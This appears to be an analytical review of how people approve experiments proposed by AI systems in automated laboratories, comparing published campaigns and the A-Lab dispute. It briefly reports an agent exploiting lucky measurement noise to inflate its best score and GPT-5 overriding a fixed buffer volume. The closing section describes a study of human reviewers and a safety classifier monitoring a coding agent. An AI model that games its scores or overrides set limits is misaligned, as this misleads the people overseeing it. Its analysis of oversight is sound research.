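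The Toronto result comes from a single run, so it needs repeating. A chemist can still easily allow for the effect by stating whether the aim is to find the best well quickly or to map the whole plate. For a quick answer, the chemist could approve 28 injections but require the agent to name its leading well after eight.

The budget also needs a stopping rule. Qin and colleagues fixed every campaign at 48 mixtures, and their agent kept testing near-copies of its best mixtures long after it had matched the target. For one target, it ran simulations to work out how to benefit from lucky measurement errors. The extra tests used up instrument time and biased the best score, as picking the highest of many noisy yields does.

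## Published campaigns: where people signed off

The Toronto team published its approval screen and a log of refused requests. Other teams tend to describe the robot and the chemistry at length and mention approvals in a sentence or two. Comparing their campaigns requires knowing who set the objective and limits, what a person approved before the robot started, how many experiments followed each approval, what people did during the run, and whether anyone refused or edited a proposal.

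### Two early robots

Adam, a robot scientist that worked on yeast, needed very little human work once it was running. Its builders first described the design in 2004 and reported its discoveries in 2009, according to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*. Adam looked for the genes behind "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believe an organism has but whose genes are unknown. Ross King and his colleagues chose the problem and supplied the existing knowledge of yeast metabolism. Adam then chose experiments to identify the genes at the lowest total cost, ran them and updated its model. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* lists only maintenance and restocking as human work during this loop. Scientists later confirmed Adam's conclusions with manual experiments. Such a check can catch a false discovery but comes too late to prevent a wasteful or dangerous experiment.

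*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger et al., 2020) describes a University of Liverpool robot that moved around a laboratory and operated its instruments, searching for mixtures that produce hydrogen from water under light. The software used Bayesian optimisation to choose batches of experiments from a space of ten variables, and the robot ran 688 experiments in eight days. The best mixtures were six times as active as the initial ones. The campaign had limits, since the software could only try experiments within that space.

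### Six newer systems compared

Later systems differ much more in what people approve. The preprint *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed biochemical reactions for robots at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where software agents handle everything after a request in plain language.

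AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, drafts instructions for a laboratory robot, and a person verifies them before the robot starts. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on set tasks rather than a discovery campaign, but it has the clearest record of a person checking the software's work. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden used software to generate 1,933 hypotheses about yeast and selected some for robots to test, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*.

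The table adds Snapp and Brown's campaign on 3D-printed structures and the Liverpool catalyst campaign of March 2026, in which chemists decided on the later batches one at a time. "Not reported" means only that the published account does not mention something, so somebody may still have checked.

| System | Who set the objective and limits | What people approved before execution | Experiments per sign-off | What people did during the run | Refusals or edits by people |
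|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Staff of both companies | Reagents, plate format and robot protocols; sign-off on single plates not reported | 1,656 to 7,809 recipes, if each round counts as one sign-off | Loaded reagents; changed materials, tools and data between rounds | Left out reagents they could not buy; refusals of plates not reported |
| AutoDNA | The user set the objective; agents chose what to vary | Not reported, apart from the user's request | As many as the agents chose | Restocking and maintenance | Not reported |
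| AutoLabs | The user | Each procedure | One procedure | Answered questions and corrected drafts | An expert corrected some errors and missed others |
| Chalmers yeast system | Researchers | Hypotheses about five of 16 amino acids | Not reported | Moved plates and restocked | Set aside the other 11 amino acids; edits to single experiments not reported |
| 3D-printed structures | Researchers | Starting settings | Not reported; over 25,000 experiments in total | Watched progress and changed settings | Many changes to settings; refusals of single experiments not reported |
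| Liverpool, March 2026 | Chemists | Batches that they had written themselves | 96 at first, then 16 | Read results and planned the next batch | Does not apply |

The Liverpool chemists both designed and approved the batches. Their campaign shows how people can adapt between batches of 16, but not how well they catch mistakes in batches that software has proposed.

### OpenAI and Ginkgo: what software checked

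Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. The laboratory breaks open bacteria, keeps their molecular machinery (called lysate), and adds DNA for the desired protein along with salts, sugars and other reagents. GPT-5's task was to reduce the cost per gram of a green fluorescent protein, a standard test protein that is easy to measure because it glows.

People made the decisions that a campaign approver would make. Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz (*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, 2026) that the two companies chose the problem together and that people set the objective and the "experimental guardrails" at the start. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols for the robots. GPT-5 could only fill in a description of a plate. Each plate held 78 recipes in four wells each, plus standards and controls.

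Software then checked the description using Pydantic, a programming library that tests whether data follow stated rules. These covered the plate layout, controls, number of repeats, available reagents and permitted volumes. Some designs failed, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as needed. Smith and colleagues do not describe anyone approving individual plates.

At the five minutes per recipe assumed earlier, approving all 29,527 recipes reported in the preprint would have taken about 2,460 hours, enough to occupy more than two full-time reviewers for the six months of the project. Reviewing each of the 480 plates for five minutes would have taken 40 hours.

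Checking the recipes before the run might have caught both of the badly flawed plates that the team discovered after running them. On one plate, GPT-5 had tried to override the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for other reagents, so the wells held more than the intended 20 µL. On the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, and the reactions made no protein. A biochemist would probably have noticed immediately that 78 recipes lacked the necessary ingredients.

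Checking every plate would still not have been worth the time. One plate holds about $13 worth of reaction mixture, at the per-litre price of the published recipe the team was trying to beat. A ruined plate also wastes plastic and about a day of incubator time, but preventing two of them would have taken 20 hours of review for each one. After the buffer mistake, the team added a software rule that applied to every later plate without further human effort. The calculation would be very different for a recipe that could injure someone or destroy an instrument.

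The team reports the two flawed plates as an error rate below 1%, but that figure includes only designs that passed the software's checks. GPT-5 may have made many more mistakes in the designs that failed them. The figure also leaves out plates that ran correctly but yielded little information.

The team also tried to screen designs for scientific merit. In the first three rounds, a second language model, told to act as a principal investigator, criticised each valid design and its justification. The next two rounds used no scoring. In the last round, the team graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric written by human experts. The best recipes came from designs that the model critic had scored both high and low, and results kept improving in the rounds without scoring. This suggests that the critic added little, although so much else changed between rounds that a modest benefit could have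 gone unnoticed.

### What people changed between rounds

| Round | Plates | Recipes | How the team chose among valid designs | Main human changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Model critic | Reformulated reagent stocks |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Model critic | Afterwards, bought reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Model critic | Afterwards, changed the DNA template and improved the lysate |
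| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | No scoring | Beforehand, gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, the benchmark paper and more data |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | No scoring | Nothing new reported |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Expert rubric | Introduced the rubric |

The plate counts add up to the preprint's total of 480, but the recipe counts add up to 28,008, 1,519 fewer than its total of 29,527. The better-known figures, over 36,000 recipes and 580 plates, are for the whole project. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes them to the six rounds, but the preprint gives the smaller totals for those rounds and does not break down the difference.

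In round 0, GPT-5's notes recorded that repeats of the same recipe on a plate varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff tested the reagent stocks by hand, diluted some so that the robot could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The typical variation on a plate fell to 17%. Nobody could have found this problem by reviewing recipes, because the fault was in the stock solutions.

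After round 1, the staff widened the campaign limits because GPT-5 had repeatedly proposed reagents that were not on its list. They asked the model to rank these reagents and bought those that were commercially available, which excluded most of the proposed enzymes. GPT-5 used the new reagents sparingly at first, but several of them ended up in the best recipes.

The largest improvement came in round 3, after the team had made several changes at once. It had switched to a different DNA template and improved the lysate. It had also given GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, the paper describing the benchmark recipe, and details such as dispensing errors and actual incubation times. Smith and colleagues credit the improvement to all of these changes together, and their campaign had no control to separate their effects.

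Round 4 is better evidence of what GPT-5 could do without new help, because the team used much the same approach as in round 3 and the model still found recipes that cost less and produced more protein. A laboratory that wants to know what its software contributes could hold everything else constant for a round.

Even someone who had approved every recipe would not have known the exact incubation conditions. The standard incubation was 20 hours without shaking, but it sometimes lasted up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy, and some sets of plates were incubated for six hours with shaking instead. Anyone approving recipes in a shared laboratory should therefore also approve how far the conditions may vary.

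### Where the 40% saving came from

The benchmark recipe, which Olsen and colleagues published in 2025, cost $1,676 per litre of reaction and made 2.4 grams of protein per litre, or $698 per gram. The best recipe from the new campaign cost $422 per gram and made 3.04 grams per litre, which implies a cost of about $1,283 per litre. The new mixture was therefore 23% cheaper per litre and made 27% more protein. Either change alone would have reduced the cost to only about $535 to $550 per gram.

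People, rather than GPT-5, seem to have been responsible for most of the saving. The salts, sugars and other reagents in the benchmark cost about $144 per litre, so even if GPT-5 had made them free, most of the $393 saved must have come from the lysate and DNA. The new recipes used 17% less lysate and 42% less DNA than the benchmark. The robots added a standard amount of each to every well, following protocols that Ginkgo's staff had written.

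It is harder to say who deserves credit for the extra protein. GPT-5's recipes had to work with less lysate and DNA, and they did, but the staff had also improved both materials. GPT-5 did contribute some useful chemistry. Before it had seen the benchmark paper, it suggested replacing expensive nucleotide triphosphates with cheaper precursors, a substitution central to the benchmark's own low cost. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory set the benchmark, called the final recipe "broadly similar" to his own, Buntz reports. He also called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

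The headline figure of $422 per gram also depended on manual work, because it comes from 2 mL tubes in which people retested promising recipes by hand. Reactions get more oxygen in these tubes. In the small wells that the robots normally used, the same recipe made only 0.29 grams per litre, compared with an estimated 0.25 for the benchmark. Another recipe made 0.72 grams per litre in the wells, although its repeats varied widely. It cost $430 per gram in tubes, so the laboratory could get nearly the full saving from a recipe that also seemed to work well in the robots' wells.

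All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which funded the work. The campaign optimised only one protein. When one of the best recipes was later tested on 12 others, six reached levels high enough to see on a standard gel. OpenAI acknowledges that improving protocols and handling reagents required human oversight. Most of that oversight happened between rounds, when people had thousands of results to learn from.

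### AutoDNA: a request without fixed ranges

The AutoDNA team published its work in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. According to 中村 (Nakamura, 2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, the laboratory's main demonstration used 11,382 machine operations to store digital data in DNA and read it back without error. The 2025 preprint reported over 9,300. Approving each operation separately would be impractical with either count, since 11,382 approvals at ten seconds each would take almost 32 hours.

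A user starts an experiment by describing the goal. A planning agent drafts procedures with help from an agent that searches the literature, and another agent removes any procedure that needs reagents the laboratory lacks. A programming agent turns the remaining procedure into code. The last agent runs the code, checks the results and reports to the planner, which decides whether to try again. Wu and colleagues describe the whole sequence as working without human intervention, though a person could approve the procedure before the programming agent writes the code.

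The user does not have to say which variables the agents may change. In one test, the goal was to make DNA with a high yield in a short time. The agents compared two washing buffers, then added a detergent and increased the concentrations of an enzyme, the DNA building blocks and cobalt chloride. The yield rose above 98%. The agents then tried to shorten the reaction, but the yield fell and they stopped. Wu and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage because the agents can find useful variables that an expert might overlook.

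This is a weakness from an approver's point of view, because cobalt chloride is toxic and a person who had approved only the request would not have known that the agents would use more of it. The stock of reagents is one of the few practical limits on the agents' choices, so whoever restocks the laboratory helps decide what it can do. A laboratory could keep most of the agents' freedom by approving a list of chemicals with a maximum concentration for each.

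The agents can also change a procedure while it waits to run. In a test with three users, one experiment needed a heater that another was already using, so the agents rewrote the code to use a different heating instrument. Handling the three requests this way saved nearly 169 minutes compared with running them one after another. If a person had approved the original procedure, the laboratory would need a rule for whether the approval still applied. The approval should probably still apply if the new instrument heats to the same temperature for the same time, but not if it has different safety limits.

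Software caught at least one serious mistake before the robot started. The programming agent had left out the step that adds reagents to the wells, and found the omission by checking its code against descriptions of the instruments. Without the correction, the machines would have heated and measured empty wells.

### AutoLabs: a person checks each procedure

AutoLabs turns a description of an experiment into a procedure for a liquid-handling robot called Big Kahuna. Panapitiya and colleagues compared its procedures with correct versions for five tasks, from preparing calibration samples to timed reactions on several plates. The correct procedures had 6 to 21 steps, so the approval unit was small enough for a reviewer to read all of it easily.

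The team tested three levels of human involvement. In the first, which was automatic, every question from the software got the same standard reply, telling it to use its best judgement. In the second, three data scientists and software engineers with little chemistry knowledge answered the questions. In the third, one engineer who knew the robot well answered questions and corrected mistakes.

For simple and moderately difficult tasks, procedures produced with non-experts' input were less accurate than those from the automatic version. Panapitiya and colleagues attribute this to unclear answers to the software's questions. However, they had told these users not to correct mistakes, so the result is better evidence about the effect of asking the wrong people for information than about how well non-experts review proposals.

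The expert improved most of the procedures but still missed several errors. In one procedure, AutoLabs left out stirring commands. In another, it assigned stirring and vial caps to the wrong plates. In the timed experiment, it set the stirring rate to zero and added an unnecessary delay, which would have ruined the timing, according to the trade publication R&D World. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that someone concentrating on the chemicals can easily miss such routine details.

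One expert is too few for a reliable estimate of how often reviewers miss errors. The software also used older models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, so newer systems may make different mistakes. But the missed errors suggest that a smaller approval unit does not guarantee a thorough check. A missing line is especially hard to notice because the reviewer has to remember what should be there.

AutoLabs checked its own drafts with language models and relied on written instructions to keep those drafts within most of the robot's limits. Ginkgo used formal rules instead. A rule that every stirred plate needs a stirring rate would have caught some of the errors that the expert missed. The two error rates are not comparable, because GPT-5 filled in recipes for a fixed protocol at Ginkgo, which is easier than writing whole procedures as AutoLabs did.

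A clear request also prevented errors before anyone had to review them. The software left out about half of the required cooling steps when the request did not mention that the plate had to cool to 25 °C at the end, but almost none when it did.

R&D World also reports that the robot fully executed only two of the five tasks, so most of the evidence concerns mistakes in written procedures. That evidence cannot show how many of those mistakes would have spoiled a real experiment.

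### Chalmers: approving questions before experiments

The Chalmers system started with about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast. A program searched them for logical rules, and the team combined those rules with measurements of the yeast's chemistry to produce 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The researchers chose to pursue hypotheses about five of these amino acids: glutamate, arginine, proline, glutamine and lysine. A language model then designed the experiments and wrote instructions for the robots.

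Choosing a subject is a quick way to screen a long list. Reviewing all 1,933 hypotheses at five minutes each would take about 161 hours, but a biologist can decide in an afternoon which amino acids matter. However, a good hypothesis about the other 11 amino acids is never tested. The Brighter Side of News does not give the researchers' reasons for preferring these five.

The most interesting result came from aminoadipate, a compound outside that selection that is involved in making lysine. The software had first predicted that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid, but the experiment did not support the predicted mechanism. The researchers fed the new measurements back into the system, which then suggested aminoadipate. When the robots tested it, growth in formic acid improved by about 7% for each additional millimole per litre. If the researchers had strictly limited the campaign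 to the five amino acids, the software would have needed new permission to test aminoadipate. The published account does not record whether anyone formally gave it.

The system's database also prevented an unnecessary experiment. The software proposed that proline might help yeast resist formic acid, but an earlier experiment had used proline as a control, which a human reviewer might not have remembered, and those results contradicted the idea.

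### Did human input end at set-up?

Snapp and Brown claimed in 2023 that meaningful human input ended at set-up in most published campaigns, but they gave no count and cited no survey. Adam and the mobile robotic chemist fit this description, while Snapp and Brown's own campaign does not. Three cases are too few to test the claim, so it remains a plausible impression from two experienced researchers.

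Most of the newer systems do not fit the 2023 description. Ginkgo's staff changed the materials, tools and data, the Liverpool chemists planned new batches, and a user of AutoLabs has to verify each procedure. The Chalmers work is closer, since the researchers mainly chose the hypotheses and handled plates, and AutoDNA fits best.

Campaign length may explain much of this difference. Snapp and Brown consider a hands-off approach reasonable for a few days but increasingly unrealistic over weeks or months. The mobile robotic chemist ran for eight days, and AutoDNA's DNA synthesis tests took less than seven hours. The Ginkgo campaign lasted six months, and Snapp and Brown's took two years. Over months or years, people learn things they could not have known at the start, and equipment and materials change.

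A survey that relied on abstracts would probably underestimate human input. The abstract of the Ginkgo preprint describes human intervention as "largely limited to" preparing, loading and unloading reagents and consumables. The new DNA template, the better lysate and the other changes appear only later in the paper. Someone who read only the abstract would therefore count the campaign as support for the 2023 claim rather than as an exception to it.

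### Why published successes are weak evidence

Researchers are more likely to publish a campaign that worked, so the number of papers cannot show which approval unit works better. Suppose 100 laboratories approve whole campaigns and 60 succeed, while another 100 approve each experiment separately and 30 succeed. If the laboratories publish only their successes, a reader will find 60 papers on campaign approval and 30 on separate approval. The reader would find the same numbers if both methods succeeded 60% of the time but only 50 laboratories used separate approval.

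The unpublished failures would also be the most useful cases for deciding what people should approve. A laboratory that lost a month because nobody noticed a bad range has little reason to write a paper about it. Publication does not guarantee that a success was real, either. The A-Lab's 2023 paper in *Nature* reported dozens of new materials and later needed a correction after outside researchers raised questions, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

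The campaigns are even harder to compare because papers use "autonomous" in different ways. Smith and colleagues use it for a laboratory where people wrote the robot protocols and loaded the reagents. Wu and colleagues use it for agents that write their own procedures and code. Panapitiya and colleagues use it in the title of a study in which a person has to verify every procedure. A company that sells laboratory automation also has a commercial reason to choose the word.

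Teams could make their campaigns much easier to compare by publishing a few counts: how many proposals the software made, how many a person saw, how many that person edited or refused, and why. Ginkgo's team knows, or could find out from its records, how many designs failed its software checks. Publishing that number alongside the two flawed plates would show how much the rules caught.

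## A disputed campaign: errors at the A-Lab and who could have caught them

The dispute over the A-Lab's 2023 paper was mostly about which compounds were on its target list and how software had analyzed the results. It was much less about the recipes, which someone approving single experiments would have spent their time reviewing.

### From a database entry to a claimed success

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, mixes powders, heats them and identifies the product. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab tried 355 recipes in 17 days and made 41 of 58 target compounds, which the paper described as novel.

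A program first searched the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures, for compounds that should be stable but had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of known crystals. It excluded compounds containing toxic, radioactive or very rare elements, and any composition listed in a handbook or in a dataset drawn from more than 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 should be stable in air. The researchers picked 58 whose ingredients they could easily get. They do not describe anyone approving individual recipes after that.

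For each target, one model proposed up to five recipes based on published syntheses of similar compounds, and another set the temperature. If no recipe gave a product that was more than half target compound, an algorithm designed new recipes until one did or it ran out of options.

The laboratory identified each product by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at angles that depend on its structure, so each structure has its own pattern of peaks. The software had no measured patterns for the targets, so it simulated them from the calculated structures. A neural network identified the substances in each sample. A second program checked the answer by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the automated fit was poor, people analysed the pattern.

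### What the critics found

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. These chemists, from Princeton and University College London, examined the 41 claimed successes and two more products that people had made by regrinding and reheating the A-Lab's samples. For 36 of these 43 products, the A-Lab team had reported that the target made up more than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of those 36.

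| Error | Compounds affected, of 36 | Example | Review that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fits the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆ | Each result |
| The structure used in the fit is not the one predicted | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ | The final claims |
| Nothing shows that the elements are ordered as predicted | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ | The target list, then each result |
| Other chemists had already reported the compound | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆, reported in 1993 | The target list |

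The counts overlap because some compounds had several errors.

The most common error concerns disorder in how atoms are arranged. In an ordered crystal of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, the magnesium and nickel atoms have separate positions, while in a disordered one they share the same positions at random. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because its calculations cannot put a fraction of an atom in one position. Real samples are often disordered, and chemists had already reported disordered versions of many of the targets.

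Mg₃NiO₄ is one of the clearest cases. The ordered compound should produce a peak near 21.1°, and the measured pattern has none. The width of the crystal's repeating unit also fits a random mixture. It is 4.2140 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in nickel oxide, and in mixtures it changes roughly in proportion to the composition. The sample's value was 4.2031, so the share of nickel among the metal atoms was about

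$$\frac{4.2140-4.2031}{4.2140-4.1718}\approx 0.26$$

The recipe called for one nickel atom in four, so the sample had the right composition. But the product was apparently a disordered mixture of a kind chemists had studied for years. It was one of the two samples that people had reheated by hand, so the mistake went unnoticed even though people did part of the work.

For other targets, X-rays cannot show whether the sample is new. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered forms of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ have nearly identical patterns. If a chemist thinks before the measurement that the known disordered form is nine times as likely to result as the new ordered one, even a perfect match leaves the chance that the sample is new at 10%.

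Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from images of the published plots. They did not know the instrument settings and fully refitted only some of the patterns. They claim only that known materials explain the data at least as well, not that their own fits are definitive.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who supervised the project with Yan Zeng, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he provided new evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients and conceded that a person could do a better refinement. An opinion article in Chemistry World quotes him as adding, "A human in the loop is still required." The evidence about ingredients does not answer the main criticism, because a disordered compound contains the same elements as an ordered one.

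*Nature* later published a correction, which *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) dates to 2026. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (*Author Correction*) withdraw one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. That left 40 claimed successes. The team reanalysed their X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, and new peer reviewers assessed this work. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%, or 36 of 57 targets. (These are not the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues examined, which included the two that people had reheated and left out products that were less than half target.)

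The team also explained that "novel" had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, drops the word from its title and acknowledges that, for many targets, the same or closely related compositions had already been reported.

The critics were therefore right about novelty. Whether the A-Lab made its targets depends partly on whether a disordered version of a target counts. The corrected paper accepts it as a success if it has the right composition and crystal structure. Leeman and colleagues consider it a different material, because disorder can change properties such as magnetism and conductivity. The A-Lab team had the original measurements, an advantage over the critics, but it was also checking its own work. The errors of interpretation that are hardest to dispute concern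 the four compounds the team no longer claims.

The same problems have come up elsewhere. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a study by Prein and colleagues, who made seven of 16 database targets and reported that six of the seven were already known.

### Reviewing proposals and reviewing results

Someone approving a recipe at the A-Lab would have seen the ingredients, their amounts and the temperature, none of which shows whether software will later misread the X-ray pattern. A reviewer could have judged all 355 recipes perfectly, and the same false claims could still have followed. Approving recipes one at a time would have helped only if the reviewer also examined the previous results before approving the next one.

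Reviewing recipes might have helped with failed syntheses. Slow reactions affected 11 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab did not make. The robots held each sample at its final temperature for only four hours, and a chemist might have asked for longer heating or for regrinding partway through. But the algorithm could not specify either, so the chemist would have had to change the campaign's methods rather than edit a recipe.

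A review of the target list could have caught more. A chemist who recognised Mg₃NiO₄ as a possible disordered mixture could have asked how the laboratory would tell the two forms apart. Software can help answer this before synthesis by simulating and comparing their diffraction patterns. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the main difference is a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°. The approver could have required a wider scan or dropped the target.

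The team relied on automatic checks to exclude known compounds, and said at the time that these checks were not exhaustive. The checks missed MgTi₄(PO₄)₆, which has an ICSD entry. A specialist could have managed a literature search for each of the 58 targets, and a simple comparison with the training data should have found the compound that the team later withdrew.

Only a review of the results could have caught the poor fits. The published model for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ left many strong peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues explained all the obvious peaks with two known barium compounds, which made up 65% of the sample, and two unreacted starting materials.

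If a crystallographer needed an hour per pattern, checking the 41 claimed successes would take about five working days, while checking one pattern for each of the 355 recipes would take about 44. Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if people have to analyse every sample. Checking only the claimed successes is a good compromise, and the robots can work on other targets in the meantime. However, this check would miss any target that the A-Lab made but failed to identify.

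A review at the end of a campaign also comes after the software has acted on its mistakes. Once the A-Lab recorded a success, it stopped looking for a better recipe for that target. It also kept a database of the reactions it had observed and used it to rule out later recipes. One misread diffraction pattern could therefore have affected several targets, though neither side has shown that this happened.

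Involving a person is not enough either. The A-Lab's procedure already called for manual analysis of poor fits, and *Nature*'s reviewers had read the paper. The critics succeeded because they knew the chemistry and asked whether a known material could explain each pattern. Software can do some of this work. *Dara* (2025) presents a program that tests several explanations of the same X-ray pattern instead of settling on one.

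### Faults in one experiment and faults across a series

The table below extends the comparison to other faults. "Documented" means a published account describes the fault, not that a different approval unit would have prevented it.

| Fault | Approving each experiment | Approving a batch | Approving a campaign | Reviewing results | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous combination inside individually safe ranges | Visible in the recipe | Visible if the reviewer reads every recipe | Visible only if the approver thinks of it | Too late | Plausible |
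| Wrong objective | Usually hidden | Usually hidden | Visible | Visible if someone asks what the best result is good for | Disputed at the A-Lab |
| Faulty assay in every run | Hidden | Hidden | Visible if the approval covers the measurement method | Visible with suitable controls | Documented |
| Instrument drift | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden, but the approver can require reference samples | Visible across the series | Plausible; slow air leaks are similar |
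| Gradual movement into an unintended region | Each step looks small | Visible if the reviewer compares batches | Preventable with tight limits | Visible across the series | Plausible |
| Unexpected result worth pursuing | Visible if the reviewer sees the last result | Visible between batches | Hidden unless the software reports it | Visible | Documented |
| Misread measurement | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden, but the approver can require a second analysis | Visible to a specialist | Documented |

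Several further cases come from Argonne National Laboratory. Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the path to autonomy*, describe building a self-driving laboratory to find solvents in which charged battery compounds last a long time. Most of the failures they report happened while people were developing the methods by hand. These failures are good evidence of what can go wrong in such a laboratory, but they do not show that anyone lost oversight by approving too much at once.

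The Argonne team reported no hazardous combinations, but it did find incompatible ones. One solvent dissolved a polystyrene plate almost immediately. Ethyl methyl carbonate, one of the most common battery solvents, also attacked the plate, but the damage appeared only over the following days. Each solvent and the plate were acceptable separately, so checking them against a list of approved materials would have missed the incompatible pairs. A person reading the full recipe could have objected if it listed the plate.

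The A-Lab counted a target as made once it made up more than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues call this threshold anomalous in solid-state chemistry, where researchers normally want a nearly pure sample so that they can measure its composition accurately. Because the software stopped at 50%, it left samples that were hard to check. Such a threshold may be acceptable for a quick screen but not for claiming a discovery.

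**Assays.** Air destroys many of the charged compounds that the Argonne team studied. When an automated needle pierced the vials to take samples, air leaked in through the holes. Such a leak can make a stable solution look unstable, and the measured lifetime may still be believable. In a later test on plates, the team found a leak because the control wells lost their colour from the top down. As with Ginkgo's stock solutions, reviewing the recipes would not have revealed the fault.

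Other faults showed up in single runs. Condensation on the plate seals distorted some spectra, and a misaligned robot once picked up an entire plate while trying to collect liquid. Someone watching the equipment or looking at the raw spectrum is more likely to catch such faults than someone studying the final numbers.

Suppose a detector's reading drifts upward by 0.2 percentage points per experiment and the random error is three points. The drift adds up to only one point across a batch of six, which nobody would notice, but to nearly 12 points across 60 experiments. A reviewer who compares each recipe only with the one before can miss a gradual change in the same way. If every proposal is 2 °C hotter than the last, 30 approvals take the reaction from 60 °C to 120 °C, though each step looks harmless. The Chemistry World article argues that a person should decide how to proceed safely when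 the data point to higher temperatures. That person needs to see the starting temperature as well as the latest one.

All the A-Lab's attempts to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead, so they counted as failures in the campaign. But the database's calculations predicted that LaMnO₃ should be highly unstable, although chemists have often made it. A bad recipe could have explained one unwanted product, but getting the same one every time suggested an error in the database. When the researchers examined the failures, they concluded that the calculation was probably wrong, which would also make the target's predicted stability unreliable.

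The Argonne team's software found good solvents only two to three times as efficiently as a well-designed random search, and the advantage shrank as untested chemicals ran out. The team was still finding promising solvents when it stopped, but too rarely to justify buying and preparing more chemicals. It based that judgement on the whole series rather than on any single proposal.

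## Experiments and usage data: how well people review many machine proposals

A reviewer can miss a fault in plain view, as the expert who checked AutoLabs' procedures did several times. There is evidence from far more reviewers in software development, where coding agents (language models that write and run programs) often request permission before they act.

### One dangerous command among many routine ones

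Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Each used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in an environment built for the study, and answered the agent's requests for permission. Partway through the session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour.

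Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a program that allows or blocks each action, and it blocked 937, or 89%. The company reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, so the rest of the table can be filled in.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
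| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 937 commands, and testers would have caught six more if they had reviewed only the commands it allowed. They blocked about 5% of the commands it missed, compared with 13.6% of all commands, so the testers and the classifier seem to have tended to miss the same ones. A laboratory that adds human review after an automatic check should therefore not assume that the two fail independently.

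Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like declining vigilance, but part of the drop could arise because testers who click quickly see more prompts and so are more likely to reach 50. Anthropic does not report how it decided when each tester would see the dangerous command.

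Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the automated alternative. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and the company doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this experiment.

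Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that a previous version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic warns in the post that the classifier should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

The task was also very different from laboratory science. A chemist reading a recipe in a familiar field would probably do better than a tester reading a line of code in somebody else's project, but nobody seems to have measured how much better. The 13.6% figure shows how poor review can become when requests are frequent and nearly always harmless, but it is not an estimate of how chemists perform.

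### Single prompts and whole plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's single permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic. This is the closest these data come to comparing approval of single requests with approval of whole plans, and the difference could mean that people review plans more carefully.

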